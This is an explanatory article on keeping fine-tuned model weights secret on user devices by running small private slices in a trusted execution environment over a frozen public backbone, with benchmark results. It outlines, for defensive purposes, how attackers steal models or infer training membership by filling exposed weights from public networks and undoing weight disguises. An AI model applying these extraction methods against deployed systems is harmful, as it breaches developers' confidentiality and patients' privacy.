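# Training a small private model slice on top of a public backbone

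## Why run only part of a neural network in secure hardware?

Training a private slice on a public backbone is a way to protect a neural network that has to run on somebody else's hardware. The developer takes a network that anyone can download (the public backbone), leaves it unchanged, and puts everything learned from private data into small added components (the private slices). The backbone runs unprotected on the device's fast processor, while the slices run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor whose memory the device's owner and operating system cannot read. The two main alternatives are to hide the whole network, or to train a whole network first and then choose which parts to hide.

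### A classifier in a camera

Suppose a firm sells a camera that helps clinics tell harmless moles from suspicious ones. Its software is an image classifier, a neural network that takes a picture and returns one of a fixed set of labels. The network is a stack of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers x and computes σ(Wx + b). The layer multiplies x by a table of numbers W, adds a second list b, and applies a simple fixed function σ, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result goes into the next layer. The numbers in W and b are the weights, which hold everything the network has learned. Multiplying by W takes nearly all of the computation. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) reports that the σ functions account for about 1.5% of the computation in VGG16, a standard image network, on a single processor thread.

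Few firms train these weights from scratch. Someone with a large computing budget has already trained a network on a huge collection of public photographs, a stage called pretraining, and posted the weights online. The camera firm downloads that network, replaces the last layer with one that matches its own labels, and continues training on, say, 50,000 photographs of patients' skin. This second stage, called fine-tuning, needs far less data and computing because the network can already detect edges, textures and shapes. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight slightly, so what the network learns from the private photographs is spread through all the layers.

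Once the firm ships the camera, the buyer owns a computer with the weights on it. Anyone who controls the operating system can read the storage and the working memory. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that encrypting the model file gives only partial protection, because the processor needs the unencrypted weights while it runs, and an attacker can then copy them from memory. According to an earlier study cited in *TZ-LLM*, most mobile apps leave their models completely unprotected.

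An attacker who can see the weights has white-box access, while one who can only submit pictures and read the answers has black-box access. The difference matters especially for two attacks.

Model stealing means building a copy, called a surrogate, that behaves like the protected model. An attacker with white-box access can just copy the file. An attacker with black-box access has to collect pictures, have the camera label each one, and train another network on the result. That usually takes tens of thousands of queries, and the copy is worse. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) found that, across several networks and datasets, surrogates of a fully exposed model were 4.24 times as accurate as surrogates of a fully hidden one. The extended version, *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), has more experiments and gives a ratio of 4.57. Both figures assume an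 attacker who can make few queries. With more queries, the black-box copy would presumably improve and the ratio would shrink.

Membership inference means determining whether a given record was in the training data. For the camera, that could reveal that a particular person was once a patient. The attack works because networks tend to make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. The attacker trains a "shadow" model on similar data, and so knows which examples were used to train it. The attacker then trains a small classifier to distinguish members from non-members using the shadow model's outputs, and applies it to the target model. White-box access makes the attack more accurate, because the attacker can also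 compute how wrong the network is on the record and in which direction training would push each weight.

Zhang and colleagues found membership inference 1.36 times as accurate with full exposure as with none. When half of the test records are members, this ratio can't exceed 2, because blind guessing is right 50% of the time, so the advantage is larger than it may seem.

### What a TEE protects

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, list three properties of the TEEs they tested. The hardware encrypts the protected memory with keys that the operating system never holds, detects tampering with that memory, and can produce a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, which a remote party can check against the manufacturer's keys. This last property, attestation, makes a TEE useful to a firm that ships devices to strangers.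 The camera can leave the factory without its private weights, and the firm's server can send them over an encrypted connection once the TEE has proved what software it is running.

Secure hardware designs differ in what they protect. Intel's SGX protects a region of a single program's memory, called an enclave. AMD's SEV, Intel's TDX and Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Arm's TrustZone, common in phones and small boards, splits the chip into a normal world and a secure world with its own minimal system. It is weaker than the other designs in one respect, because it isolates memory without encrypting it.

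### Where the fifty-fold slowdown comes from

Researchers who divide networks nearly always reject the obvious plan of putting the whole classifier in a TEE, and they cite the same figure, a slowdown of up to 50 times. The figure comes from Tramèr and Boneh, who were studying cloud servers, and both Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues take it from them.

Tramèr and Boneh ran MobileNet, a small image network, in an SGX enclave on one thread of a desktop processor, and it classified 16 images per second. An unprotected Nvidia TITAN XP, then a high-end graphics card, classified 900, or 56 times as many. Most of this gap would probably have existed without the enclave, because the comparison is between one processor thread and a graphics processor (GPU).

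SGX did add overhead of its own. Processors of that period reserved 128 MB for protected memory, while VGG16 takes about 500 MB, so the enclave had to keep moving encrypted pages in and out. Using up to four threads sped up MobileNet by less than 1.5 times. Still, the main limitation was that the enclave had no fast, trusted processor.

### How far this holds in 2026

On servers, the memory and speed limits that favored running only part of a network in secure hardware have mostly disappeared. According to an Intel support note last reviewed in June 2026, the limit on SGX memory used to be 256 MB and is now up to 512 GB per processor socket on some Xeon server chips. Nvidia has also extended the protected area onto the GPU, starting with the H100. The processor's trusted execution environment (TEE) and the GPU check each other's credentials through attestation and encrypt the traffic between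 them, so a large model can run at GPU speed without the machine's operator seeing the weights.

This reduces throughput only slightly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) reports a 4–8% throughput loss for language models on the H100. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 1–3% with a well-configured system, though standard serving software lost 30–40% until they fixed its settings. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes Dell and SpaceXAI using the feature to protect proprietary weights on customers' own premises, a problem close to the camera firm's. The fifty-fold argument is therefore out of date for anyone shipping a model to a customer with that class of machine.

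Most devices do not have a GPU that supports confidential computing. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists four GPUs for the company's confidential containers, the H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, all in a host with AMD's or Intel's virtual-machine TEE. The list includes no cards from GeForce, NVIDIA's consumer line. The DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, also lacks the feature despite its newer Blackwell chip, according to the forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*. Li and colleagues put the price of an H100 at about $30,000 in June 2024 and that of a GeForce RTX 4090 at under $2,000. Their comparison leaves out the RTX Pro card, so the premium for a protected GPU may have narrowed, but a server card is still impractical in a device such as a clinic's camera.

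Support for secure hardware on ordinary PCs has, if anything, declined, because Intel has deprecated SGX on end-user devices. Arm hardware remains an option, but it has limits too. Abdollahi and colleagues report that OP-TEE, a widely used system for TrustZone, has 32 MB of secure memory and that vendors deny it access to the GPU. *TEE-X* (2026), a framework for running large vision models in TrustZone, still does its layer arithmetic on the main processor because using the GPU from the secure side could expose the weights.

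The strongest evidence against dividing models comes from Wang and colleagues, who ran whole language models inside TrustZone on a small Rockchip board. They expanded the secure memory on demand and gave the secure world access to the board's neural processor, a chip designed for this kind of arithmetic. Without that chip, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt. With the chip and faster loading, the protected models generated text only 1.3–4.9% more slowly than unprotected ones and took 5.2–28.3% longer to produce the first token. The system is a prototype on one board, and it needs a special driver inside the secure world. A firm that builds its own cameras could perhaps install such a driver, but one that sells an app for other people's phones presumably could not.

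Arm's CCA may eventually make it easier to run a whole network in secure hardware. It lets software create protected virtual machines as needed, and *Confidential Computing on Arm* (Mordaunt, 2026) explains how such a machine can take exclusive control of a GPU after checking its credentials. Abdollahi and colleagues estimated an overhead of at most 22% for whole models under CCA, but they had to count instructions in a simulator because no CCA hardware existed in early 2025. In July 2026, developers were still adding support for the GPU feature to Linux.

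*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) also names limited availability and unprotected accelerators as the obstacles to the newer designs. That seems right. The case for hiding only part of a network now depends on the device. It is weak in a data centre, still good on a PC with a gaming card, and debatable on Arm boards.

### What the attacker can do

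Whether a divided network is safe depends on who is attacking it. Zhang et al. and Li et al. use nearly the same threat model, which applies from here on.

The attacker is the device's owner, or malicious software with the same powers, and controls everything outside the TEE, including the operating system, ordinary memory, the GPU and all data passing between the GPU and the TEE. The attacker knows or can work out the network's architecture, and can download the same public models and datasets as the firm. The secrets are the weights and the training data, not the input pictures, which already belong to the attacker.

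The TEE gives the attacker only predicted labels (such as "suspicious"), without confidence scores. Zhang and colleagues support this assumption with a survey of 24 popular Android apps covering eight kinds of task, in which every app returned only a label. The number of queries is also limited to less than 1% of the number of training examples, which would be under 500 for the camera.

The query limit is the less natural of the two assumptions, because someone who owns a camera can point it at pictures all day. Zhang and colleagues justify the limit mainly by its use in related work, but a firm could enforce one. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest building a maximum number of inferences into the protected software, which would shut itself down on reaching it.

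The threat model excludes physical attacks on the TEE, such as disturbing the chip's voltage, and side channels, which are leaks through timing or memory-access patterns. Li and colleagues argue that physical attacks may take more effort than they are worth. Excluding them is still a large concession when the attacker has physical possession of the device, and Abdollahi and colleagues note that TrustZone has suffered serious attacks in practice. But the exclusion separates the question of whether the hardware is secure from the question of whether dividing the network leaks information even when the hardware is perfectly secure.

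The baseline for the second question is a network that runs entirely inside the TEE. An attacker can still learn something from the labels it outputs, and none of these schemes is designed to prevent that. A divided network meets this baseline if its exposed part reveals no more to the attacker than the labels already do.

### Two orders of work

A firm can divide its network after or before training. In partition after training, it fine-tunes the whole classifier on the patients' photographs and then picks some layers or weights to shield, meaning to store and compute inside the TEE. Everything else goes to the GPU, including weights that the private photographs have altered. Zhang and colleagues found that exposing these weights leaks nearly as much as exposing the whole network. In partition before training, the firm keeps the downloaded network as a frozen, exposed backbone and trains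 only the shielded slices on the photographs, so the exposed weights are ones the attacker could have downloaded anyway. The backbone and slices form a hybrid model, which has to match the accuracy of the ordinary fine-tuned classifier, called the reference model, with slices small enough to run in the TEE.

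## Why does dividing a model after training leak what it learned?

A thief who can see part of a fine-tuned network can fill in the rest from the public network it was built on. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark from this idea and tested five published schemes, all of which divide the network after training. On average, none protected the model much better than leaving all of it exposed.

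### The five schemes

Zhang and colleagues gathered 15 papers from 2018 to 2023 that split networks between a TEE and a GPU. They set aside five that did not fit the threat model, sorted the other ten into five families, and rebuilt one scheme from each family using the settings from its paper.

DarkneTZ shields the layers nearest the output. In the benchmark, this was only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a label. Serdab shields the layers nearest the input, here the first four. Magnitude, published in 2022, shields the 1% of individual weights with the largest absolute values, along with the σ functions, which the papers call non-linear layers. SOTER shields a random 20% of the layers and multiplies the weights in the others by secret numbers, whose effect the TEE later reverses. ShadowNet shields only the σ functions and gives the GPU all the other layers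 after adding random numbers to their weights and shuffling the order of the weights.

Most of the designers had reasons to think these cuts were safe. In *DarkneTZ*, Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2020) argued that early layers learn general features and the last layers learn task-specific ones. They found that hiding the output layer alone reduced membership inference to random guessing, with 3% overhead. In *SOTER*, Shen, Qi and colleagues (2022) reported that their method protected against model stealing about as well as full shielding. In *ShadowNet*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) aimed to reveal only the model's answers and some facts about its architecture. According to Zhang and colleagues, DarkneTZ and Magnitude had done well in their own tests because the attackers in those tests did not start from a pretrained network.

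Elgamal and Nahrstedt (2020) designed *Serdab* to keep a household's video private from the company running the hardware, and never tried to hide the weights. They shielded the early layers because the output of later layers looks less and less like the original picture. Serdab's benchmark score is therefore evidence about whether hiding early layers protects a model, not about whether the system keeps video private.

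### How the attack fills the gaps

To build the surrogate, the attacker starts from a public network with the same or an equivalent architecture. The attacker copies every private weight the device exposes over the corresponding public one and leaves the public values in place for the hidden parts. The attacker then submits a few pictures to the protected model, records the labels, and trains the combined network on the labeled pictures until its parts work together.

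For membership inference, the attacker studies the surrogate instead of the original because they can see the surrogate's confidence scores. If the exposed weights fit a training picture unusually closely, the surrogate will also tend to give that picture a high confidence score.

If the weights are disguised, an attacker also has to undo the disguise, and the public network helps with that too. ShadowNet shuffles a layer's filters, which are small blocks of weights that each detect one pattern, and adds random numbers to each filter. But it uses fewer sets of random numbers than there are filters, so some filters share a set. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a layer of 64 filters goes to the GPU as 76, which means the 64 filters share 12 sets. Subtracting one filter from another that shares its set cancels the random numbers. To undo the shuffling, the attacker compares each recovered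 filter with those in the public network and takes the position of the closest match. Fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, so this matching works well enough that Zhang and colleagues recovered more than 95% of the positions.

In Sun and colleagues' description, ShadowNet also multiplies each filter by a secret number, a step missing from Zhang and colleagues' account. This scaling probably would not have protected the model. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes a later attack, ArrowMatch, that treats each block of weights as an arrow and matches arrows by direction, which scaling does not change. The attack then estimates the arrows' lengths from labeled queries.

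The problem extends beyond image networks. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes two attacks on disguised weights, including ArrowMatch, and both rely on comparison with a public model. *MirageNet* (2026) likewise explains that even a network with every weight disguised can be recovered because the private weights are highly similar to public ones.

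### What the benchmark found

The main experiments tested three image networks (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16) on each of four datasets, for 12 combinations. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes, STL10 has 10 classes of objects and animals, and UTKFace contains faces that the networks classified into four racial categories. Under the 1% query limit, the attacker got fewer than five labels per class on CIFAR-100.

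The table gives results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, then averages over all 12 combinations. The averages are multiples of the attacker's accuracy against a fully shielded network.

| Protection | Stealing accuracy, ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 | Membership inference accuracy, same case | Average stealing multiple | Average membership multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.63% | 82.75% | 4.28 | 1.39 |
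| DarkneTZ | 70.11% | 81.10% | 3.92 | 1.28 |
| Serdab | 78.01% | 82.92% | 4.03 | 1.34 |
| Magnitude | 74.84% | 67.55% | 3.91 | 1.25 |
| SOTER | 79.28% | 76.31% | 3.76 | 1.16 |
| ShadowNet | 78.51% | 83.73% | 4.28 | 1.39 |
| Full shielding | 15.41% | 50.00% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

(The paper's introduction gives slightly lower multiples for an unprotected network, 4.24 and 1.36.) TEESlice, which divides before training, had a stealing multiple of 1.23 in the same test.

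For ResNet18, DarkneTZ defended best against model stealing, but it removed only about a sixth of the advantage an attacker gains from seeing the whole model. ShadowNet, which disguises every exposed weight, was on average no better than no protection.

The multiples need careful interpretation because they depend on how well an attacker does with labels alone. On UTKFace, such an attacker already reaches 45–49%, so even an unprotected network gives a multiple of only about 2, compared with 5 to 7 on CIFAR-100. The label-only baseline also looks weak in places. On CIFAR-10, where blind guessing is right 10% of the time, the label-only surrogates scored between 15% and 24%, even though they too started from a pretrained network. An attacker who trained more carefully on the same few labels might do better, which would shrink the multiples. The divided networks would be no safer, though, because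 their surrogates would still classify about as well as before.

Li and colleagues later added two larger networks, ResNet34 and VGG19, for 20 combinations in all. The multiples for the five schemes ranged from 3.85 to 4.56, compared with 4.57 for no protection. Magnitude replaced SOTER as the best defense against stealing, largely because its multiple on ResNet34 was only 2.14. On ResNet34 with CIFAR-10, Magnitude held the attacker to 14.31%, close to the 12.07% for full shielding. So a scheme can work in a particular case, but a firm would not have known to pick this one.

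### The search for a safe setting

An obvious remedy is to shield more. For each scheme except ShadowNet, which has no setting to adjust, Zhang and colleagues increased the hidden part step by step and reran the attacks. They measured the cost as the shielded share of computation, meaning the arithmetic operations done in the TEE as a percentage of the model's total (the papers write %FLOPs). If A(C) is the attacker's accuracy under setting C, and A(full) the accuracy against a fully shielded network, a setting counts as safe when

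|A(C) − A(full)| < Δ

for some small tolerance Δ. They looked for the safe setting with the smallest shielded share.

The share of the arithmetic that had to be shielded to stop model stealing averaged 82% when layers were hidden from the output end, 95% from the input end, 91% for large weights and 95% for random layers. In 35 of the 48 combinations of scheme, network and dataset, only hiding the whole network was enough. The search used coarse steps, which may slightly exaggerate these results. For Magnitude and SOTER, for example, it jumped from hiding 90% of the weights or layers to hiding all of them. Still, a firm that has to shield nine-tenths of the arithmetic has little reason left to divide the network.

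The exceptions followed no obvious pattern. Hiding AlexNet starting from the output end required hiding 100% of the computation on both CIFAR datasets but 39% on STL10 and UTKFace. On UTKFace, hiding large weights required 61% for ResNet18 and, in Li and colleagues' extended table, 5% for ResNet34, a deeper network of the same design. The camera firm would therefore have to attack its own classifier at many settings to find a safe one, and presumably repeat this after each retraining. Even then, it would know only that the setting resists the attacks it tried.

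### Does every exposed weight carry private information?

Both papers attribute the leak to training the model before dividing it. They argue that fine-tuning updates every weight, so all the weights come to depend on the private data, including those that end up on the GPU. An attacker with the public network can use the weights on the GPU to recover much of what the firm wanted to hide. The papers conclude that a firm should expose only weights it has never trained on private data.

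The DarkneTZ result is good evidence for this. When only the last layer is hidden, the attacker has to learn that layer from a few hundred labels. When the whole network is shielded, the attacker has the same labels and the same public starting point. The only difference is access to the fine-tuned weights of the earlier layers, which raised stealing accuracy from 15% to 70% in the ResNet18 case. Fine-tuning may change each weight only slightly, but together these changes account for most of the model's value to an attacker.

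However, the search for safe settings suggests that not every changed weight is useful to an attacker, even though each depends on private data. Stopping membership inference by hiding layers from the output end required hiding only 17% of the computation on average, and never more than 24% in the 12 main combinations. Mo and colleagues seem to have been roughly right that information about individual training pictures sits mostly in the later layers, though hiding just the last one was not enough. On AlexNet with STL10, the firm could have exposed about 60% of the computation without noticeably helping a thief.

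A weaker version of the diagnosis still holds. Some of the changed weights are harmless, but nobody can reliably tell which ones before running the attacks.

Some newer methods depend on such a way existing. *TensorShield* (2025) still divides the model after training but shields only the blocks of weights that it identifies as critical. *DistShield* reports that protecting 0.013% of the parameters reduces stealing accuracy tenfold, with the replacement values chosen so that they do not stand out. If this result held up against an attacker who starts from the public network, the case for dividing before training would be much weaker.

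There is some reason for doubt. An attacker can always ignore the exposed weights and train on labels alone, so no defense can make a sensible attacker do worse than under full shielding. In the benchmark's 12 main combinations, the gap between no protection and full shielding was always less than sevenfold. A tenfold drop therefore suggests either quite different test conditions or an attacker who trusted the altered weights when discarding them would have worked better. It is also easier to break a network by changing a few weights than to hide what the other weights contain.

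Alternatively, instead of fine-tuning every layer, a firm could freeze the early layers at their public values, train only the last few and shield those. This is the simplest form of partition before training, and eNNclave, a system from 2020, worked this way.

Shen and colleagues object that public weights in the exposed layers make a model less accurate because they aren't suited to its particular task. They report an accuracy drop of 1.1–5.5% for the fastest divided system in their comparison, which was probably eNNclave. Zhang and colleagues left eNNclave out of the benchmark because of its accuracy loss, but the size of the loss they found is unclear. They give it as 34%, and also as about ten times TEESlice's average loss of 0.34%, which would be about 3.4%. The lower figure fits Shen and colleagues' range much better. Even a few percent could matter for a camera that screens moles,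 and a frozen network with new layers only at the end can't adjust its early features to pictures of skin.

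## How is the private slice trained on the public backbone?

The easiest private slice to train is a set of new final layers on a frozen public network. *eNNclave* (Schlögl and Böhme, 2020) presents tools for building such models, which cut an ordinary model file at any layer and turn the private final layers into a program for an SGX enclave. One of its motivating cases is a company that puts face recognition on employees' laptops and doesn't want a thief to recover the faces.

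### Training only the last layers

In their main test, Schlögl and Böhme trained VGG-16 to recognize 67 kinds of indoor scene on 5,360 pictures. The frozen early layers held 14 million weights and the private final layers held 5 million. To measure how much freezing hurt performance, they retrained the network twice, once with every weight free to change and once with only the final layers free. They repeated this with a different public starting point, and again with a small text classifier that predicts star ratings from reviews.

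| Task | Public starting point | All layers retrained | Only the ending retrained | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 59.7% | 57.1% | 4.4% |
| Indoor scenes | Photographs of places (Places365) | 62.9% | 60.1% | 4.5% |
| CD reviews | Book reviews | 48.5% | 47.0% | 3.1% |

The text result is weak evidence because the gap is only three reviews in a test set of 200. The two image results are more reliable. They also suggest that the choice of public network matters about as much as whether it is frozen, since the frozen network pretrained on images of places scored slightly higher than the fully retrained network pretrained on images of everyday objects.

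Protection slowed the scene classifier by a factor of 17, to 1.3 seconds per picture. Starting the enclave took more than half of that time, but a device that classifies many pictures would start it only once.

The accuracy losses of 3.1–4.5% in the table suggest that the 34% in the TEESlice papers is a typo for 3.4%.

But Zhang and colleagues tested eNNclave with only the last layer private, whereas Schlögl and Böhme's private ending for images had three layers with weights. Training a single layer on top of a frozen network can greatly reduce accuracy. In *NetTailor* (Morgado and Vasconcelos, 2019), a simple classifier on frozen features averaged 63.05% accuracy over five image datasets, while the paper's own method, which also leaves the public weights unchanged, averaged 84.47%. On a dataset of car models, the scores were 52.80% and 90.56%. A loss of 34% is therefore possible, and it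 would better explain why Zhang and colleagues left eNNclave out of their benchmark. The lower figure still seems slightly more likely, but a firm should test this on its own data before relying on either number.

Morgado and Vasconcelos attribute the poor results to differences between the original training images and the new ones that a frozen network cannot correct. By its last layers, a network trained to name everyday objects has discarded much of the information it did not need for that task, and some of that information may be what distinguishes one mole from another.

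*Gecko* (2026) partly remedies this by giving the private part frozen features from several depths of the public network instead of only the last. The private part still sits at the end, so unlike NetTailor, it cannot change what the frozen layers do with a picture. Gecko's private part runs on a server that computes on encrypted data, not in a TEE.

### Detours around frozen layers

Morgado and Vasconcelos designed their method for a robot with many recognition tasks, not for secrecy. The robot could hold one large network in memory and swap a small set of weights for each task. The method leaves the public layers unchanged and adds small trainable paths around them. Morgado and Vasconcelos call these paths proxy layers, and in TEESlice the same components are the private slices.

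A slice takes the output of one backbone layer and adds its own result to the output of a later one. For the third layer of a network, the calculation is

x₃ = α₃·L₃(x₂) + α₂₃·A₂₃(x₂) + α₁₃·A₁₃(x₁)

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the outputs of the first three layers, and L₃ is the frozen third layer. The slice A₂₃ runs from layer 2 to layer 3, alongside L₃, while A₁₃ runs from layer 1 to layer 3, bypassing two frozen layers. The α values are importance numbers between 0 and 1 that scale each contribution. Layer 4's weights never change, but its input, the mixture x₃, now reflects the private data, so this design can adjust features in the middle of the network.

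In the ResNet networks, a "layer" here means a block of two convolutions, each of which computes every output point from a 3×3 patch of its input. A slice is smaller because it has a single convolution, which computes each output point from one input point, after shrinking the feature map where necessary. With 256 channels (numbers per point) going in and coming out, the block has 2 × 9 × 256 × 256 = 1,179,648 weights and the slice has 256 × 256 = 65,536, so the slice has one-eighteenth as many weights and needs one-eighteenth of the arithmetic.

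The drawback of this saving is that a convolution that takes input from only one point cannot detect a new shape. It can only recombine what the backbone has already detected there, so the backbone has to supply most of the useful patterns.

Training sets the importance numbers along with the slice weights. Each path into a layer, including the frozen layer itself, has an adjustable number a, and its importance is

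α = e^a / (the sum of e^a over all paths into that layer)

The importance numbers at each layer therefore add up to 1, so one path can gain importance only if others lose it. Morgado and Vasconcelos start with a = 2 for frozen layers and a = −2 for slices. With three slices feeding a layer, the frozen path begins with an importance of about 0.95 and each slice with about 0.017, so the new model at first behaves almost exactly like the public network. They found that this reduced overfitting, which is when a model memorizes the training pictures instead of learning what they have in common.

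### What the training rewards

Training lowers a single number, the loss, by making many small adjustments. The NetTailor loss has three parts:

loss = Σᵢ CE(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + γ₁·E[C] + γ₂·Ω

The first part penalizes errors. For each training picture xᵢ with correct label yᵢ, the cross-entropy CE is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network f assigns to yᵢ. The cross-entropy is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

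E[C] penalizes complexity, measured as the amount of arithmetic the model is expected to need. A path whose arithmetic costs C adds

C × (1 − r − r_in − r_out)

to the total. The term r = 1 − α treats low importance as a probability that the path can go. The other two terms cover the cases where a path becomes useless because nothing reaches its starting point (r_in) or nothing uses its output (r_out). Adding the probabilities like this assumes that the events never overlap, which Morgado and Vasconcelos admit may be false, but the penalty still pushes training towards cheaper paths.

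The last part, Ω, compares the model with a teacher, which is an ordinary fine-tuned copy of the same public network. In the camera firm's case, this could be the reference model. Ω adds up the squared differences between the teacher's output and the new model's output at every layer:

Ω = Σₗ ‖tₗ − xₗ‖²

The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much the second and third parts count, and Morgado and Vasconcelos used 0.3 and 10. Without a teacher, their models matched ordinary fine-tuning only on the largest of three datasets, a set of about 100,000 photographs of house numbers, which was an easy task with plenty of examples.

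Training updates only the slices, the importance numbers and a new output layer, though the error signal passes back through the frozen layers to reach the slices. Morgado and Vasconcelos then delete slices with importance below 0.05 and some of the least important frozen layers. They retrain what is left without the complexity penalty, repeat this with different numbers of deleted layers, and keep the smallest model within 0.5% of the teacher's accuracy.

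On three datasets, the final models closely matched fine-tuning. The selection rule required this, so the more informative result is that they needed only about 1.9 million new weights per task, on a backbone of 21.3 million.

### From NetTailor to TEESlice

NetTailor's complexity penalty is about 20 times as large for a frozen layer as for a slice, so training tends to shift work from the backbone to the slices. That makes sense on a robot, where all the arithmetic runs on the same chip. In the camera, the backbone runs on the fast GPU and the slices run in the slow, protected TEE, so the firm would rather keep the frozen layers and remove slices. Zhang and colleagues adopted NetTailor's training framework but found that it left too many slices for a TEE, so they replaced the final pruning with their own.

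They used ResNet18 as the backbone throughout, even when the reference model was an AlexNet or a VGG16. The hybrid model does not need the same architecture as the model it replaces. They say they chose ResNet18 because it is NetTailor's default, although most of Morgado and Vasconcelos's experiments used the larger ResNet34.

A slice connects each pair of backbone layers that are fewer than three apart, so a backbone of N layers starts with 2N − 3 slices. For 18 layers that is 33, compared with 153 if a slice joined every pair. The NetTailor experiments give some support for leaving out the long connections. With ResNet34 on a flower dataset, models that started with one slice per layer reached 96.05% accuracy, while those that started with every pair connected reached 95.58%. Longer connections helped most on the house-number dataset, where they allowed a smaller model with slightly lower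 accuracy.

The firm trains all these slices together, with a loss that penalizes both error and complexity. (Zhang and colleagues don't mention a teacher here. If they didn't use one, that would probably hurt training most when the private dataset is small.) They call the trained result a densely sliced model. It should be about as accurate as the reference model but has too many slices to run well in a TEE.

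Pruning starts by removing every slice with an importance number under 0.05, a cutoff borrowed from NetTailor. The firm then sets the lowest accuracy it will tolerate:

tolerated accuracy = (1 − δ) × reference accuracy

Zhang and colleagues set δ to 1%. The firm also chooses how many slices to remove at a time, n, and how many rounds to run. Each round has three steps:

1. Measure the accuracy of the current hybrid model.
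2. If it is above the tolerated accuracy, save a copy of the model and remove the n slices with the smallest importance numbers.
3. Retrain the model, whether or not step 2 removed anything.

After the last round, the firm ships the most recently saved copy. Zhang and colleagues split the reference model's training time equally between the dense stage and the pruning stage.

### Pruning a four-layer network by hand

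Zhang and colleagues illustrate TEESlice with a four-layer backbone. Three slices, A₁₂, A₂₃ and A₃₄, join neighboring layers. Two more, A₁₃ and A₂₄, join layers that are two apart. Layers 1 and 4 are three apart, so no slice connects them. This makes five slices in total, which matches the formula's 2 × 4 − 3.

Suppose the camera firm trains the densely sliced model and gets these importance numbers, which are invented for the example:

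| Into layer | Frozen layer | Slice from the previous layer | Slice from two layers back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | A₁₂: 0.28 | none |
| 3 | 0.79 | A₂₃: 0.18 | A₁₃: 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.56 | A₃₄: 0.35 | A₂₄: 0.09 |

The reference model classifies 80% of the test photographs correctly. The 1% tolerance is relative, so the lowest tolerated accuracy is 0.99 × 80% = 79.2%. The first cut removes A₁₃, whose importance of 0.03 is below 0.05. The firm then runs three rounds and removes at most one slice in each.

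| Round | Slices at the start | Accuracy | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A₁₂, A₂₃, A₂₄, A₃₄ | 79.9% | Saves the model, removes A₂₄, retrains |
| 2 | A₁₂, A₂₃, A₃₄ | 78.9% | Removes nothing, retrains |
| 3 | A₁₂, A₂₃, A₃₄ | 79.4% | Saves the model, removes A₂₃, retrains |

In round 2, the model has not yet adapted to losing A₂₄, and more training brings it back above the accuracy threshold. This is why the procedure continues after a failed check. In round 3, A₂₃ is still the least important slice, so the firm removes it and trains a model with two slices. The procedure ends before a fourth round can test whether two slices are enough, so the camera gets the saved three-slice model, which has an accuracy of 79.4%.

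If the four backbone layers are the same size, each slice needs 1/72 of the backbone's arithmetic, so the five original slices would need 6.9% and the final three 4.2%. The TEE also has to run the output layer and the σ functions.

The procedure may miss the smallest adequate model because it removes the slices with the lowest importance numbers without checking how each removal affects accuracy, and it never puts one back. A low importance number can also understate the influence of a slice that produces large outputs. The tolerance doesn't seem to have been strict in practice either, since several of the hybrid models that Li and colleagues report score more than 1% below their reference models. Perhaps the accuracy checks during pruning used different images from the final test.

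### Why pruning needs no attack tests

None of these imperfections exposes private weights. When a model is partitioned after training, shielding fewer weights leaves more of them exposed, which is why attacks are tested at every setting. In the example above, the exposed weights were the same four public layers in every round, and removing A₂₄ deleted a private component without moving it to the GPU. The firm can therefore decide what to prune based only on accuracy and TEE computation. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about δ, n, the 0.05 cutoff and the number of rounds, which affect how much the TEE has to compute but not what leaks.

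The argument depends on freezing everything the firm exposes. Schlögl and Böhme considered also retraining some layers outside the enclave, which might have recovered some of the lost accuracy. They left this for future work because they had no good way to measure how much those layers would reveal.

It also covers only the weights. The private data influences which slices survive, so the hybrid model's layout reveals a little about that data, although the threat model already assumes that the attacker knows the layout. The data that the slices send back to the backbone is a more serious concern. In eNNclave, features enter the enclave once and only an answer comes out. Schlögl and Böhme warned that leakage would need more careful study if connections skipped across the boundary, and TEESlice consists largely of such connections. An attacker who could read the slices' inputs and outputs could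 try to work out their weights, so the TEE has to disguise that traffic.

### What the owner has to supply

The firm needs a backbone that suits its pictures. A poor match reduces accuracy but doesn't affect secrecy, and the slices can only partly make up for the loss. The backbone also has to be public already, or something the firm is willing to give away. An unreleased network that the firm pretrained itself would be a bad choice, because every camera would contain an unprotected copy.

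It also needs the private photographs with their labels, and time for a new training run. Zhang and colleagues say the hybrid and reference models take the same total time to train, but a firm starting from nothing has to train both, because the pruning rule needs the reference model's accuracy as a target. This roughly doubles the work.

A firm that already sells a fine-tuned classifier can't simply convert it. One might hope to subtract the public weights from the fine-tuned ones and shield only the difference. For one layer, with public weights W and a difference D, the fine-tuned result would be

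(W + D)x = Wx + Dx

If the GPU computed Wx and the TEE computed Dx after ordinary fine-tuning, the TEE would do as much multiplication as if it ran the whole layer. Ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly every weight, so D is the same size as W. The private part therefore has to be small from the start of training, whether it consists of the slices described here or the LoRA adapters that Li and colleagues use for language models.

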